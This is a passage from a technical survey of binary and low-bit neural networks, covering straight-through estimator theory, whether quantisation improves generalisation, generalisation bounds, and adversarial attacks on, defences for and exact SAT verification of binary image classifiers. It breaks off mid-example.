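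Eilers and colleagues proved that the new kernel settles to a fixed value in wide networks before training, and that it stays there during training if the activation function is smooth. They have no proof that it stays there for the sign function, so they took the limit of the smooth case and tested it by simulation. They trained 500 networks with sign activations and two hidden layers of 500 units on a small regression task with 15 training points on a circle. The networks' average prediction was close to the one calculated from the kernel, and most individual networks stayed within two standard deviations of it. The average prediction also matched well with only 100 units per layer.

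This is a good match, but on a very easy task. The theory also assumes real-valued weights that change very little during training, so it can't describe a binary weight that jumps from −1 to +1.

### How training unfolds over time

In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025) simplified the network further so they could follow training from start to finish. Their model is linear, with quantised weights and inputs, and the inputs are normally distributed before rounding. Training uses each example only once and updates latent weights with the identity surrogate.

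When the number of weights is very large, two quantities are enough to follow training: the average squared size of the latent weights, and how well the latent weights match the true weights. Random fluctuations cancel, so both quantities follow ordinary differential equations. The derivation assumes that the latent weights' errors look like random noise with no preferred direction. Simulations with 500 to 900 weights closely matched the equations.

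With quantised weights, the error on new data stays on a plateau, then drops abruptly and settles at a final level, which is lower with more bits. The timing and size of the drop depend heavily on the quantisation range, from −ω to ω. At 3 bits, a narrow range (ω = 0.25) slowed training and left a high error, while moderate and wide ranges made the drop come earlier and led to lower errors. Someone who stopped training during the plateau could wrongly conclude that the network had finished learning.

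However, widening the range does not always reduce the final error. Suppose every true weight is 1, the inputs are not quantised, and there is no noise and no penalty on large weights. In this model, 3 bits give seven evenly spaced values. The table uses Ichikawa and colleagues' formula for very small learning rates and compares the error after training with the error if every weight took the allowed value closest to 1.

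| Range ω | Weight values after training | Error after training | Error with closest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.20 | 0.8 (50%) and 1.2 (50%) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 1.35 | 0.9 (78%) and 1.35 (22%) | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| 1.50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

At a range of 1.35, straight-through training ends with three and a half times the error of simple rounding. If the target is 1, a quantised weight of 0.9 is 0.1 too low, so the gradient pushes its latent weight up. Once the latent weight crosses the threshold, the quantised weight becomes 1.35, which is 0.35 too high, and the gradient pushes back 3.5 times as strongly. The latent weights therefore gather at the threshold and keep crossing it. The quantised weights spend 78% of the time at 0.9 and average exactly 1, but individual weights are often at 1.35, the worse of the two values. A smaller learning rate doesn't fix this.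 Li and colleagues had seen the same kind of problem in theory, when latent weights converged but their signs did not settle.

Quantising the inputs as well raised the final error and slowed training. With 3-bit inputs, the error sometimes rose temporarily before settling.

Low precision can also make training more stable. With full-precision weights and no penalty, training converges only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the average squared input. Without rounding, the average squared input is 1, so the limit is 2. A quantiser that allows only −1, 0 and +1 rounds about 38% of the inputs to zero, which lowers the average square to 0.62 and raises the limit to about 3.2. Other quantiser ranges can increase the average square, which lowers the limit.

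### What the proofs leave out

The table lists the settings of the main mathematical results.

| Analysis | Layers trained | Weights | Activations | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Two | Real | Binary | Unlimited, normally distributed |
| Long and colleagues | First of two | Real | Quantised | Unlimited, classes at right angles |
| Jeong and colleagues | First of two | Binary | Binary | Finite, normally distributed |
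| Eilers and colleagues | Any number, very wide | Real | Smooth, with sign as a limit | Finite |
| Ichikawa and colleagues | One, linear | Quantised | Quantised inputs only | Normally distributed, each example used once |

None of them proves that straight-through training lowers the loss of a deep network of ordinary width with sign activations. The noisy-network derivation extends to many layers and explains where the gradient estimate comes from, but it doesn't guarantee that following the estimate lowers the loss. Only Jeong and colleagues prove convergence with both binary weights and binary activations, and their network has a single trainable filter.

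All five analyses also use plain gradient descent or its continuous-time version, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues found adaptive optimisers such as Adam crucial for deep binary networks. Schoenbauer and colleagues' theorem covers Adam, but it only compares one weight surrogate with another and doesn't show that either reduces the loss.

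## 2016 to 2026: do fewer bits make a network generalise better?

Many papers on low-bit networks say that quantisation regularises, meaning that it prevents overfitting and so improves performance on new data, but the evidence for that improvement is weak. Fewer bits often shrink the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data, mostly because the network fits its training data less well.

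### Rounding as noise

The claim that fewer bits improve generalisation goes back to BinaryConnect. Courbariaux and colleagues likened their method to DropConnect, a regulariser that replaces a random half of the weights with zeros at each training step. Both methods run the network with corrupted weights but update the uncorrupted ones, so the network has to learn to give correct answers despite the corruption. On CIFAR-10, binary weights slowed training and raised the training loss but lowered the error on held-out images, as dropout does. Courbariaux and colleagues repeated the claim that binary weights help to regularise in their 2016 BinaryNet paper. However, BinaryConnect's full-precision baseline had no regulariser, and the benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues trained both binary and full-precision networks with data augmentation.

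Later papers, including *QReg* (2022), tested the idea more broadly. *QReg* began with quantisation as the only regulariser, but neither the quantised nor the full-precision models reached good accuracy until both also had weight decay. Quantisation may have had some regularising effect, but it could not replace an ordinary regulariser.

*Smaller Models, Better Generalization* (2019) rounded trained networks to between 16 and 2 bits and found that accuracy peaked at a certain number of bits. It suggests that rounding may move a network to a better minimum. But for each total number of bits, it tried several ways of dividing them between the whole-number and fractional parts, and kept the one with the best test accuracy. That selection can produce a small peak by chance.

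### When the smaller gap belongs to the worse model

*TernaryLM* makes the regularisation claim for language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The usual measure of their error is perplexity. If P(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, the perplexity over n tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(xᵢ)).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, the same as if it chose at random among 50 tokens.

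The experiment trained two language models with the same architecture on the same children's stories. One had ternary weights in most layers, and the other used full precision.

| Weights | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | 55.7 | 58.4 | 1.05 |
| Full precision | 8.1 | 28.3 | 3.5 |

The paper concludes from the ratios that ternary weights prevent overfitting. The full-precision model did overfit badly, as expected with 132 million weights and 12.9 million training tokens. But it was still much better on new stories, where it gave the correct token a typical probability of 3.5%, compared with 1.7% for the ternary model. Even on its training stories, the ternary model's perplexity was about twice the full-precision model's perplexity on new stories. The ternary model would therefore still have been much worse on new stories if it had done as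 well on them as on its training stories.

An experiment shows that quantisation is useful regularisation only if the quantised model has a lower error on new data than a full-precision model trained with ordinary regularisation. Later scaling laws for precision describe how much worse models of many sizes perform with fewer bits.

Small classifiers show the same pattern. In *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Aggregated Binary Activated Neural Networks with Probabilities over Representations* (2021), Fortier-Dubois, Leblanc and colleagues trained networks with up to 100 units per layer to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and to predict people's income bracket from census data.

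| Network | Digits: training error | Digits: test error | Income: training error | Income: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary activations only | 0.1% | 2.7% | 4.9% | 18.6% |
| Binary weights only | 1.3% | 2.7% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Both binary | 2.3% | 3.6% | 15.7% | 16.5% |

On the digits, binary weights halved the gap without changing the test error. On the income data, networks with binary weights had a test error 2.2 percentage points lower, as expected from real regularisation. However, a network with binary activations, real-valued weights and only eight hidden units had a test error of 15.2%, so making the network smaller worked better than making its weights binary. The three kinds of network also used different training algorithms, which may account for some of the differences.

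### Counting the possible networks

There is a theoretical reason to expect a smaller generalisation gap with fewer bits. A network with N weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bN) possible settings, and the fewer settings there are, the less likely it is that one of them fits the training data by luck.

Take one network, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and test it on m independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the probability of its true error exceeding its measured error by more than ε is at most

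e^(−2mε²).

Training chooses a network after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every network it could have chosen. The probability that at least one of them is this misleading is no larger than the sum of the individual probabilities, 2^(bN) · e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the counting bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((bN ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

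For 10,000 weights, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.06 at 1 bit and 0.33 at 32 bits. A binary network that misclassifies 2% of its training examples would therefore misclassify at most about 8% of new ones, and a 32-bit network with the same training error would misclassify at most about 35%.

The bound depends on the total number of bits, bN. A binary network with 320,000 weights has the same guarantee as a 32-bit network with 10,000, so adding weights to make up for low precision removes some or all of the advantage. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a network with a weaker guarantee does not necessarily have a larger generalisation gap.

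The bound is too loose to rule anything out for networks of ordinary size. BinaryConnect's MNIST network had about 2.9 million weights and 50,000 training images, which gives a limit of 450 percentage points on the gap between training and test error. Its test error was 1.29%, so the real gap was at most 1.29 points. Bringing the bound down to 5 points would take about 400 million training images.

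### Bounds that depend on what training found

The counting bound charges the same price for every setting of the weights. PAC-Bayes bounds charge less for settings that seemed likely in advance. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) They compare two probability distributions over networks: a prior P, chosen before seeing the data, and a posterior Q, which training produces. The price is the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from P. A slightly simplified form of the bound is

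gap ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)),

where the gap is now for a network drawn at random from Q. If P gives all 2^(bN) networks the same probability and Q picks just one, the divergence is bN ln 2, and the result is almost the counting bound.

*Dichotomize and Generalize* (Letarte, Germain and colleagues, 2019) applied this to networks with sign activations and real-valued weights. The prior and posterior are both normal with variance 1, with the prior centred on the initial weights w₀ and the posterior on the learned weights w. In a network with one hidden layer, the divergence is ½‖w − w₀‖². Moving a million weights by 0.01 each gives a divergence of 50, whereas choosing one setting of a million binary weights gives about 693,000.

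The distribution over weights also solves the problem of the zero derivative. Averaged over Q, the output of a single sign unit is

erf(w·x / (√2 ‖x‖)),

where erf is a smooth S-shaped function. For the unit with weights (0.4, −0.3) and input (1, 1), the average is 0.056, although the unit itself outputs +1. Like Bartlett and Downs with their random weights in 1992, Letarte and colleagues could therefore use ordinary gradient descent, and they used it to minimise the bound itself.

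With more layers, they had to approximate by treating the inputs of each unit as independent. The approximation multiplies the penalty for changing early layers by the widths of the later ones, so the bound gets worse with depth. Fortier-Dubois and colleagues avoided this multiplication by computing the probability of every possible pattern of activations in each layer. A layer of d units has 2^d patterns, so the exact method works only for layers of up to about 13 units, but its bounds stayed fairly stable up to eight hidden layers.

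The table gives results for separating low digits from high ones. Its last two columns are upper limits on the true error that hold with high probability (95% in Letarte and colleagues' experiments). The ensemble is a majority vote of all networks in Q. The vote is wrong only when at least half the networks are wrong, so the ensemble's error is at most twice the average error of its members.

| Training | Training error | Test error | Limit for a random network | Limit for the ensemble |
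|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letarte: low error only | 0.4% | 1.9% | Empty | Empty |
| Letarte: minimise the bound | 4.9% | 5.2% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Letarte: same, prior learned from half the data | 2.6% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Fortier-Dubois: low error only | 2.5% | 4.2% | 99.8% | Empty |
| Fortier-Dubois: minimise the bound | 5.6% | 5.8% | 16.2% | 32.4% |

Networks trained to minimise the bound had smaller gaps but higher test errors than networks trained only for low error, the same trade-off as in TernaryLM. The theory provided no guarantee for the networks with the lower test errors.

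The best PAC-Bayes bound came from learning the prior on half of the training data and computing the bound on the other half, which is close to ordinary testing on held-out data. A plain test set gives an even tighter bound here. With 17,500 test images that played no part in training or choosing the network, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the network's true error is at most 0.9 points above its test error. For the network with a test error of 1.9%, the bound is 2.8%. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why networks generalise than for certifying the error of a particular network.

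**Compression bounds** use the same idea with a different prior. Suppose we fix a file format before training, and the prior gives a network that compresses to K bits a probability of 2^(−K). The penalty for choosing that network is then K ln 2, however many weights it has. Letarte and colleagues cite 2019 work by Wenda Zhou and others that obtained an informative bound at ImageNet scale this way.

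A language model must be compressed a great deal before such a bound is informative. At 1.58 bits per weight, TernaryLM's 132 million weights would take up 209 million bits. With 12.9 million training tokens, the bound can guarantee that the model's rate of wrong next-token guesses rises by no more than 10 percentage points on new text only if the model fits in about 370,000 bits, or 47 kilobytes. The ternary weights would have to shrink by another factor of 560. Even this is optimistic, because the calculation treats tokens as independent, and neighbouring words in a story are not. Bounding perplexity would take further work, because Hoeffding's inequality requires an upper limit and perplexity has none. Going from 16 bits to 1.58 makes the file only ten times smaller, so low precision alone is far from enough to give an informative bound for a model trained on so little text.

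### A two-layer network that is really a perceptron

None of these bounds accounts for the straight-through estimator. Ying connects the estimator to generalisation by asking how much the trained network would change if one training example were different.

The network has k hidden units that output 0 or 1, and computes

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aⱼ · step(wⱼ·x),

where each output weight aⱼ is fixed at +1 or −1. Training uses one example at a time and a hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least ρ. With the identity as surrogate derivative, each update adds η · y · aⱼ · x/√k to the weights of unit j, where y is the right answer, −1 or +1.

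If all hidden weights start at zero, the units receive the same updates apart from the sign aⱼ. Their weights therefore always equal aⱼ · u/√k for a single shared vector u. When u·x is positive, exactly the units with aⱼ = +1 switch on, and when it is negative, exactly the others do, so the network's answer is the sign of u·x. If the network is wide enough, every correct answer also clears the threshold ρ, and training changes u only after a mistake or a tie:

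u ← u + η · y · x.

This is Rosenblatt's perceptron rule. Ying uses the reduction to replace the discontinuous loss with a convex one, max(0, −y · u·x), whose slope exactly matches the straight-through update, but does not present the reduction as new.

Now suppose the same training procedure runs on two datasets of m examples that differ in a single example. When both runs draw the same example, the squared distance between their weight vectors grows by at most η²R², where R is the largest length of an input. When they draw the one that differs, which happens once in m steps on average, the distance itself can grow by up to 2ηR. Adding this up over T steps, Ying shows that the expected gap in the convex loss is at most about

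2.2 · R² · e^(T/(2m²)) · √(Σ η²).

With m² training steps and a suitable learning rate, the expected loss on new data is at most the loss of any fixed comparison vector plus a constant times 1/√m.

A classifier can have a low value of this loss and still make many mistakes. Training starts from zero, so dividing the learning rate by ten divides u, the loss and the bound by ten without changing any of the classifier's answers. The bound can therefore be arbitrarily small for a classifier that is often wrong, and Ying notes that it does not by itself control the error rate.

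A separate result does, for data that some linear classifier separates with a margin. Let u* be a unit vector for which y · u*·x is at least γ on every example. Each correction raises u·u* by at least ηγ, while the squared length of u rises by at most η²R². After M corrections, ηγM is therefore at most ηR√M, so M is at most R²/γ². With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, training makes at most 100 corrections in total. In a single pass through 10,000 examples, each example is new to the classifier when it arrives, so the expected error on new data, averaged over the pass, is at most 1%. This bound applies to a classifier taken from a random step of the pass, but not necessarily to the final one.

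One example can still change a classifier's answer for particular inputs. Suppose every right answer is +1 and two datasets differ only in their first input, which is (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. All remaining inputs are (0.71, 0.71). In both runs the weights never change after the first correction, so the two classifiers give opposite answers for (1, −1), no matter how much data follows.

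A larger limitation is that the learned classifier is linear, so however many hidden units the network has, it can't solve the matching task that a single perceptron can't solve. The hidden weights are also real numbers of unlimited precision, so the theorem shows that straight-through training can generalise but doesn't show that fewer bits help.

### Flat minima

The most popular explanation for how quantisation could improve generalisation is that it leads training to flat minima. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move some distance in any direction. A rounded network's loss has zero slope between jumps, but that slope doesn't show whether the loss stays low beyond the nearest jump. At a flat minimum, the loss stays low across many jumps, as it does in the dense clusters of solutions in the binary perceptron.

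If the errors from rounding with step size s behave like independent noise, spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, the average loss after rounding is approximately

L(w) + (s²/24) · (the sum of the second derivatives of L at w).

The second term is a penalty on curvature, so quantisation-aware training should tend towards flatter regions. Removing one bit doubles s and quadruples the penalty. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) illustrates this with a one-dimensional loss that has a sharp, a wide and a flat minimum. Training with rounding leads to the flat one, where the loss is 13.8 after rounding, although a sharper minimum has a lower loss in full precision. The example shows that rounding does little harm at flat minima, but it doesn't show whether they also do better on new data.

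Flatness is also hard to define. A network that computes w₂ · max(0, w₁x) computes the same function whether its weights (w₁, w₂) are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). But with one training example, x = 1 and a target of 1, the second derivatives of the squared error with respect to the weights add up to 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. Two networks that give identical answers can therefore differ about 50-fold in measured sharpness.

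Javed, Le and Salzmann (2024), in *QT-DoG*, give the strongest experimental case for flat minima. They used PACS, a set of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, trained it on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. They quantised only the weights.

| Bits per weight | 32 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
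| Accuracy on the unseen style | 84.7% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 82.8% |

Training with a 7-bit quantiser raised accuracy on all five datasets tested, from an average of 63.8% to 66.2%. Moving the trained weights in random directions also raised the loss less than it did after ordinary training. Rounding a trained network to 7 bits without further training lowered accuracy on PACS to 83.7%, so the benefit came from training with the quantiser.

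A control experiment fits their explanation less well. If rounding works because it acts as noise, random noise should work too. The smallest noise they tried, up to 0.000005 per weight, raised accuracy to only 85.6%, and noise of up to 0.0001 lowered it to 82.9%. Rounding to 7 bits causes errors larger than 0.0001 whenever the weights that share a scale span more than about 0.026, as they probably do in most of this network. Rounding therefore seems to do something that random noise of similar size doesn't.

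The gain also depends on when and how the network is quantised. Quantising after 4,000 training steps instead of 2,000 reduced the gain from 3.1 points to 0.4, and using one scale per layer instead of one per channel halved it. Javed and colleagues chose 7 bits because that gave the best accuracy on the unseen styles, and they list the difficulty of choosing the number of bits in advance as a limitation. Below 5 bits there was no gain, so their results do not support the claim for binary or ternary weights.

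### When quantisation hurts on shifted data

Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with the same kind of test in *Quantization Meets OOD* ("out of distribution", meaning data of a different kind from the training data). They quantised activations as well as weights. OfficeHome and DomainNet are larger collections of everyday objects in several styles.

| Dataset and bits | Familiar styles: full precision | Familiar styles: quantised | Unseen style: full precision | Unseen style: quantised |
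|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, 4 bits | 96.4% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 57.4% |
| OfficeHome, 3 bits | 78.4% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 38.2% |
| DomainNet, 4 bits | 62.0% | 61.0% | 41.0% | 39.1% |
| DomainNet, 8 bits | 62.0% | 61.0% | 41.0% | 39.1% |

On PACS, quantisation lowered accuracy by 16 points on familiar styles and by 28 on the unseen one, so it also made the network less robust to the shift in style.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to pre-training. ImageNet's labelled photographs may already include much of what the test is supposed to hold back, so they started from a network pre-trained without labels. When they switched to ImageNet pre-training, their 4-bit accuracy on unseen art paintings rose from 51.1% to 76.5%. This does not explain the whole gap, because Javed and colleagues' 7-bit network scored 89.1% on the same paintings. Quantised activations and the lower number of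 bits probably account for some of the rest. The two groups agree that 4-bit accuracy on PACS falls below full precision, and differ only on how far. Their results conflict at 7 and 8 bits on DomainNet, where one group gained 3.9 points and the other lost 1.9.

The studies also disagree about whether quantisation leads to flatter minima. Jiang and colleagues plotted the loss around their trained networks and found that 4-bit training had made it sharper. *QGen* (2024) reports that quantisation led to flatter minima and better results on distorted data. The curvature penalty assumes that rounding errors are small and random, but at 4 bits or fewer they are neither small nor random.

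To test whether sharpness causes the damage, Jiang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards flatness. On DomainNet at 8 bits, this raised accuracy on the unseen styles from 39.1% to 41.1%, slightly above full precision. On PACS at 4 bits, it lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 55.7%. They traced the failure to the quantiser's scale factors, which received conflicting gradients from the two parts of the loss. A method that freezes some of these gradients reached 59.4%, still 26 points below the full-precision network, which was trained without the flatness term.

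## 2017 to 2026: disturbed inputs and weights, from attacks to proofs

Sign units ignore most small changes in their inputs, so binary networks might resist adversarial examples better than ordinary networks do. Much of their apparent advantage in early tests came from attacks that failed because the gradients were uninformative. For small binary networks, researchers can now prove, without relying on attacks, that no adversarial example exists within a given limit on the input change.

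### An early claim and its warning

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, some in full precision and some with binary weights and activations in the hidden layers. They attacked each network with a single step along the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest full-precision network classified 17% of the attacked images correctly, and the largest binary network classified 78% correctly.

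They concluded that binary networks resist some attacks better than full-precision networks and do about as well against the rest. But they warned that gradient masking could give a false sense of security, and their own results show signs of masking. Adding a small learned scale factor to the binary network's hidden layers reduced its accuracy under attack from 78% to 16%, although its error on ordinary images fell from 2.3% to 1.2%.

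They also tried an attack that needs no access to the network's gradients. The attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the target's answers, then uses the substitute's gradients. This reversed the ranking, with the full-precision network scoring 73%, the scaled binary network 54% and the unscaled one 39%. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the unscaled network's drop from 78% to 39% means that its own gradients were misleading.

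Another of their networks drew the weights of one layer at random on every run. With 64 filters in its first layer, it kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps of a strong attack that reduced nearly all the full-precision networks to zero. After 1,000 steps, its accuracy was 38%. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) argue that this is also masking, because random weights give the attacker a different gradient at each step without removing the adversarial examples.

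### Why following the gradient misleads

A gradient attack on a binary network, like training, needs a surrogate derivative, so it follows the gradient of a smoother network. In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) varied one input of a small binary network and compared its outputs with those of the smoother network. The two behaved so differently that the gradient was of little use.

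They therefore searched the binary network directly. An integer programming solver can find the most damaging change within a given limit, but it soon becomes too slow. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, it took an average of 27 seconds per image for two hidden layers of 100 units and 777 seconds for two layers of 200. With larger changes, most runs reached the 30-minute time limit.

Their faster method works backwards from the last hidden layer. It picks a few units there whose flips would favour the wrong answer, looks for activations in the previous layer that would cause those flips, and continues back to the pixels. This resembles how Friesen and Domingos chose targets for hidden units in training. Khalil and colleagues allowed this search and a repeated gradient attack three minutes each per image, on networks with two to five hidden layers. On nearly all the networks, the search caused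 errors more often than the gradient attack, which had therefore made them look more robust than they were.

Large output scores also mask gradients. A classifier usually turns its scores a₁, a₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function,

pₖ = e^(aₖ) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼ),

and the loss is −ln p for the right class. The derivative of this loss with respect to a wrong class's score equals that class's probability. Suppose there are two classes and the right one leads by 200 points. The wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a 32-bit number stores as exactly zero, and the gradient vanishes. Multiplying both scores by 0.01 cuts the lead to 2 and raises the probability to 0.12. The network still gives the same answer for every image, because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

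Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, retested binary networks with this kind of rescaling. They chose the factor for each network or image, since a factor that is too small also weakens the gradient. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 8 of its 255 levels. The ordinary attack takes 20 gradient steps from a random starting point, and the 20-start version repeats this from different points.

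| Network | No attack | Ordinary attack | 20 starts | Rescaled attack, one start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.2% | 27.0% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, both binary | 87.7% | 8.6% | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.3% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.5% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, both binary | 89.7% | 78.0% | 59.3% | 0.01% |

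A change of scale removed almost all of the accuracy of the binary VGG-16, which had looked remarkably robust. Two results had already given reason to doubt that robustness. Giving the ordinary attack more steps did not make it more effective, and adversarial examples built for a full-precision network fooled the binary one more often than examples built from its own gradients.

Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in binary networks designed for ImageNet, which usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and include scale factors. Ordinary gradient attacks succeeded on these networks every time.

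### Seven binary networks under ten attacks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison, in *ARBiBench*. They trained ResNet-18 in full precision and with seven binary methods, including BinaryNet, XNOR-Net, Bi-Real Net and ReActNet. They ran four attacks that use the network's weights and gradients (white-box attacks) and six that don't (black-box attacks). Some black-box attacks use the network's output scores, and others use only its final answer.

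The next table shows what share of its normal accuracy each network kept, averaged over the attacks in each group. The binary columns give the lowest and highest shares among the seven networks.

| What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10: full precision | CIFAR-10: binary | ImageNet: full precision | ImageNet: binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 32.2% | 6.1–20.8% | 14.2% | 27.1–50.5% |
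| Output scores | 27.9% | 24.1–32.6% | 10.9% | 19.5–21.7% |
| Final answer only | 50.7% | 73.3–78.1% | 64.4% | 73.1–77.6% |

Under white-box attacks, every binary network was less robust than the full-precision one on CIFAR-10 and more robust on ImageNet. Gradient masking can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because it would have made the binary networks look more robust. It could explain part of their greater robustness on ImageNet, although Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in networks of this type.

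Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause of the reversal by building a ten-category version of ImageNet. The full-precision network was more robust than BinaryNet with 6,000 images per category, as in CIFAR-10, but less robust with 1,200, close to the usual number for ImageNet. Making both networks one-eighth as wide also put BinaryNet ahead, but changing the image resolution did not. Binary networks therefore seem to compare best with full-precision ones on robustness when data or capacity is limited, though the evidence comes from one binary method and one attack.

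They summarise binary networks as consistently more robust to black-box attacks, but their detailed results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, five of the seven binary networks did worse than the full-precision network against attacks that use the output scores. On ImageNet, the binary networks' advantage in the last row of the table comes entirely from one of the two attacks. Against the other, the full-precision network kept 79.3% of its accuracy, while the binary networks kept 66.6% to 71.9%.

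Their robustness score may also favour weaker networks. A network whose accuracy falls from 40% to 20% gets the same score as one that falls from 70% to 35%. The weaker network classifies fewer images correctly to begin with, and those may be easy ones that are also hard to disturb. None of the networks tested is robust by ordinary standards. On ImageNet, white-box attacks could change each pixel by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the more common limit of 0.03 reduced the binary networks' accuracy to zero.

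### When rounding magnifies a disturbance

Rounding activations can remove a small disturbance or enlarge it. If the allowed values are whole numbers, activations of 0.2 and 0.4 both become 0, and the difference disappears. But 0.4 and 0.6 become 0 and 1, so the same difference of 0.2 grows to 1.

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues compared the first layer's activations for original and attacked images, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding reduced the difference between activations when the attack changed pixels by only a few of their 255 levels, but increased it when pixels changed by more than 3 levels.

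Each later layer can magnify the disturbance it receives. If every layer increased it by 20%, it would be 165 times as large after 28 layers. By then, it is too large for rounding to remove, and rounding magnifies it further. Random sign networks magnify small differences in a similar way, but these measurements come from trained networks.

The table gives Lin and colleagues' results for a 28-layer network with quantised activations. The attack takes one gradient step and changes each pixel by up to 8 levels.

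| Activation bits | Full precision | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 84.9% | 42.0% |
| Ordinary training, attacked | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| With penalty, no attack | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| With penalty, attacked | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

At 5 bits, the network lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images but 9 points under attack, a drop that testing only on ordinary images would not have revealed.

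The penalty in the last two rows is Lin and colleagues' remedy. For each layer's weight matrix W, they add

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

to the training loss, where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength. A matrix with WᵀW = I leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so the penalty discourages layers from magnifying disturbances. It raised the full-precision network's accuracy under attack by 10 points, and quantisation then added up to 2.7 more. Most of the gain therefore came from the penalty, and a one-step attack is a weak test of robustness.

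*A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) applies the same idea to rounded weights. If rounding changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch any input measures how much error that layer can introduce. Designers can calculate this factor from the weights alone.

Rounding the pixels before they enter the network avoids the build-up across layers. *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Panda, Chakraborty and Roy, 2019) reduced each colour value from 256 levels to 4. The new levels are 64 apart, so a change of up to 8 can move only 48 of the 256 original values to a different level, those close to a boundary. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to 82%, but accuracy under attack was still about 79%. The attack again used a single gradient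 step, and the rounding could have masked the gradient.

### Training binary networks to resist attacks

The most reliable defence is adversarial training, which teaches the network to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. Galloway and colleagues found it difficult to choose when to start the attacks on a network with binary weights. The network might not learn to classify even ordinary images if they started too early. If they started too late, many latent weights were already so far from zero that their signs rarely flipped, and the network could hardly adapt.

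Adversarially trained networks scored higher when they were larger. With 64 filters in the first layer, they scored 80% in full precision and 67% with binary weights and activations. With 256 filters, they scored 85% and 86%. Panda and colleagues also report that adversarial training is difficult for binary networks and that adding units and weights helps. Both groups measured these results with one-step attacks.

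Under stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, making the weights alone binary clearly lowers accuracy. In Li, Wang and Xin (2020), *An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Deep Neural Network Models*, an adversarially trained ResNet-20 scored 76.3% on ordinary images and 46.7% under a 20-step attack. With binary weights it scored 66.8% and 40.7%. Both versions kept 61% of their accuracy under attack, so binary weights made the network less accurate but not more fragile. Gupta and Ajanthan found a similar gap with ResNet-18. Their strongest attacks left the full-precision network with 47.2% accuracy and networks trained with three different binary methods with 39.3% to 42.1%.

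### How a sign unit becomes a counting rule

The failure of one attack does not prove that others will fail. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 network that scored 22.8% under a gradient attack, but an exact check showed that it classified only 11.1% of the test images correctly under every allowed change.

Binary networks suit exact checks because logic can describe them without approximation. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) showed how to translate a whole network into a formula for a satisfiability (SAT) solver. Given a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, a SAT solver either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist.

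For example, take a unit with three inputs of −1 or +1 and weights (+1, −1, +1). Suppose that, after combining the bias and the normalisation, it outputs +1 when

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.4.

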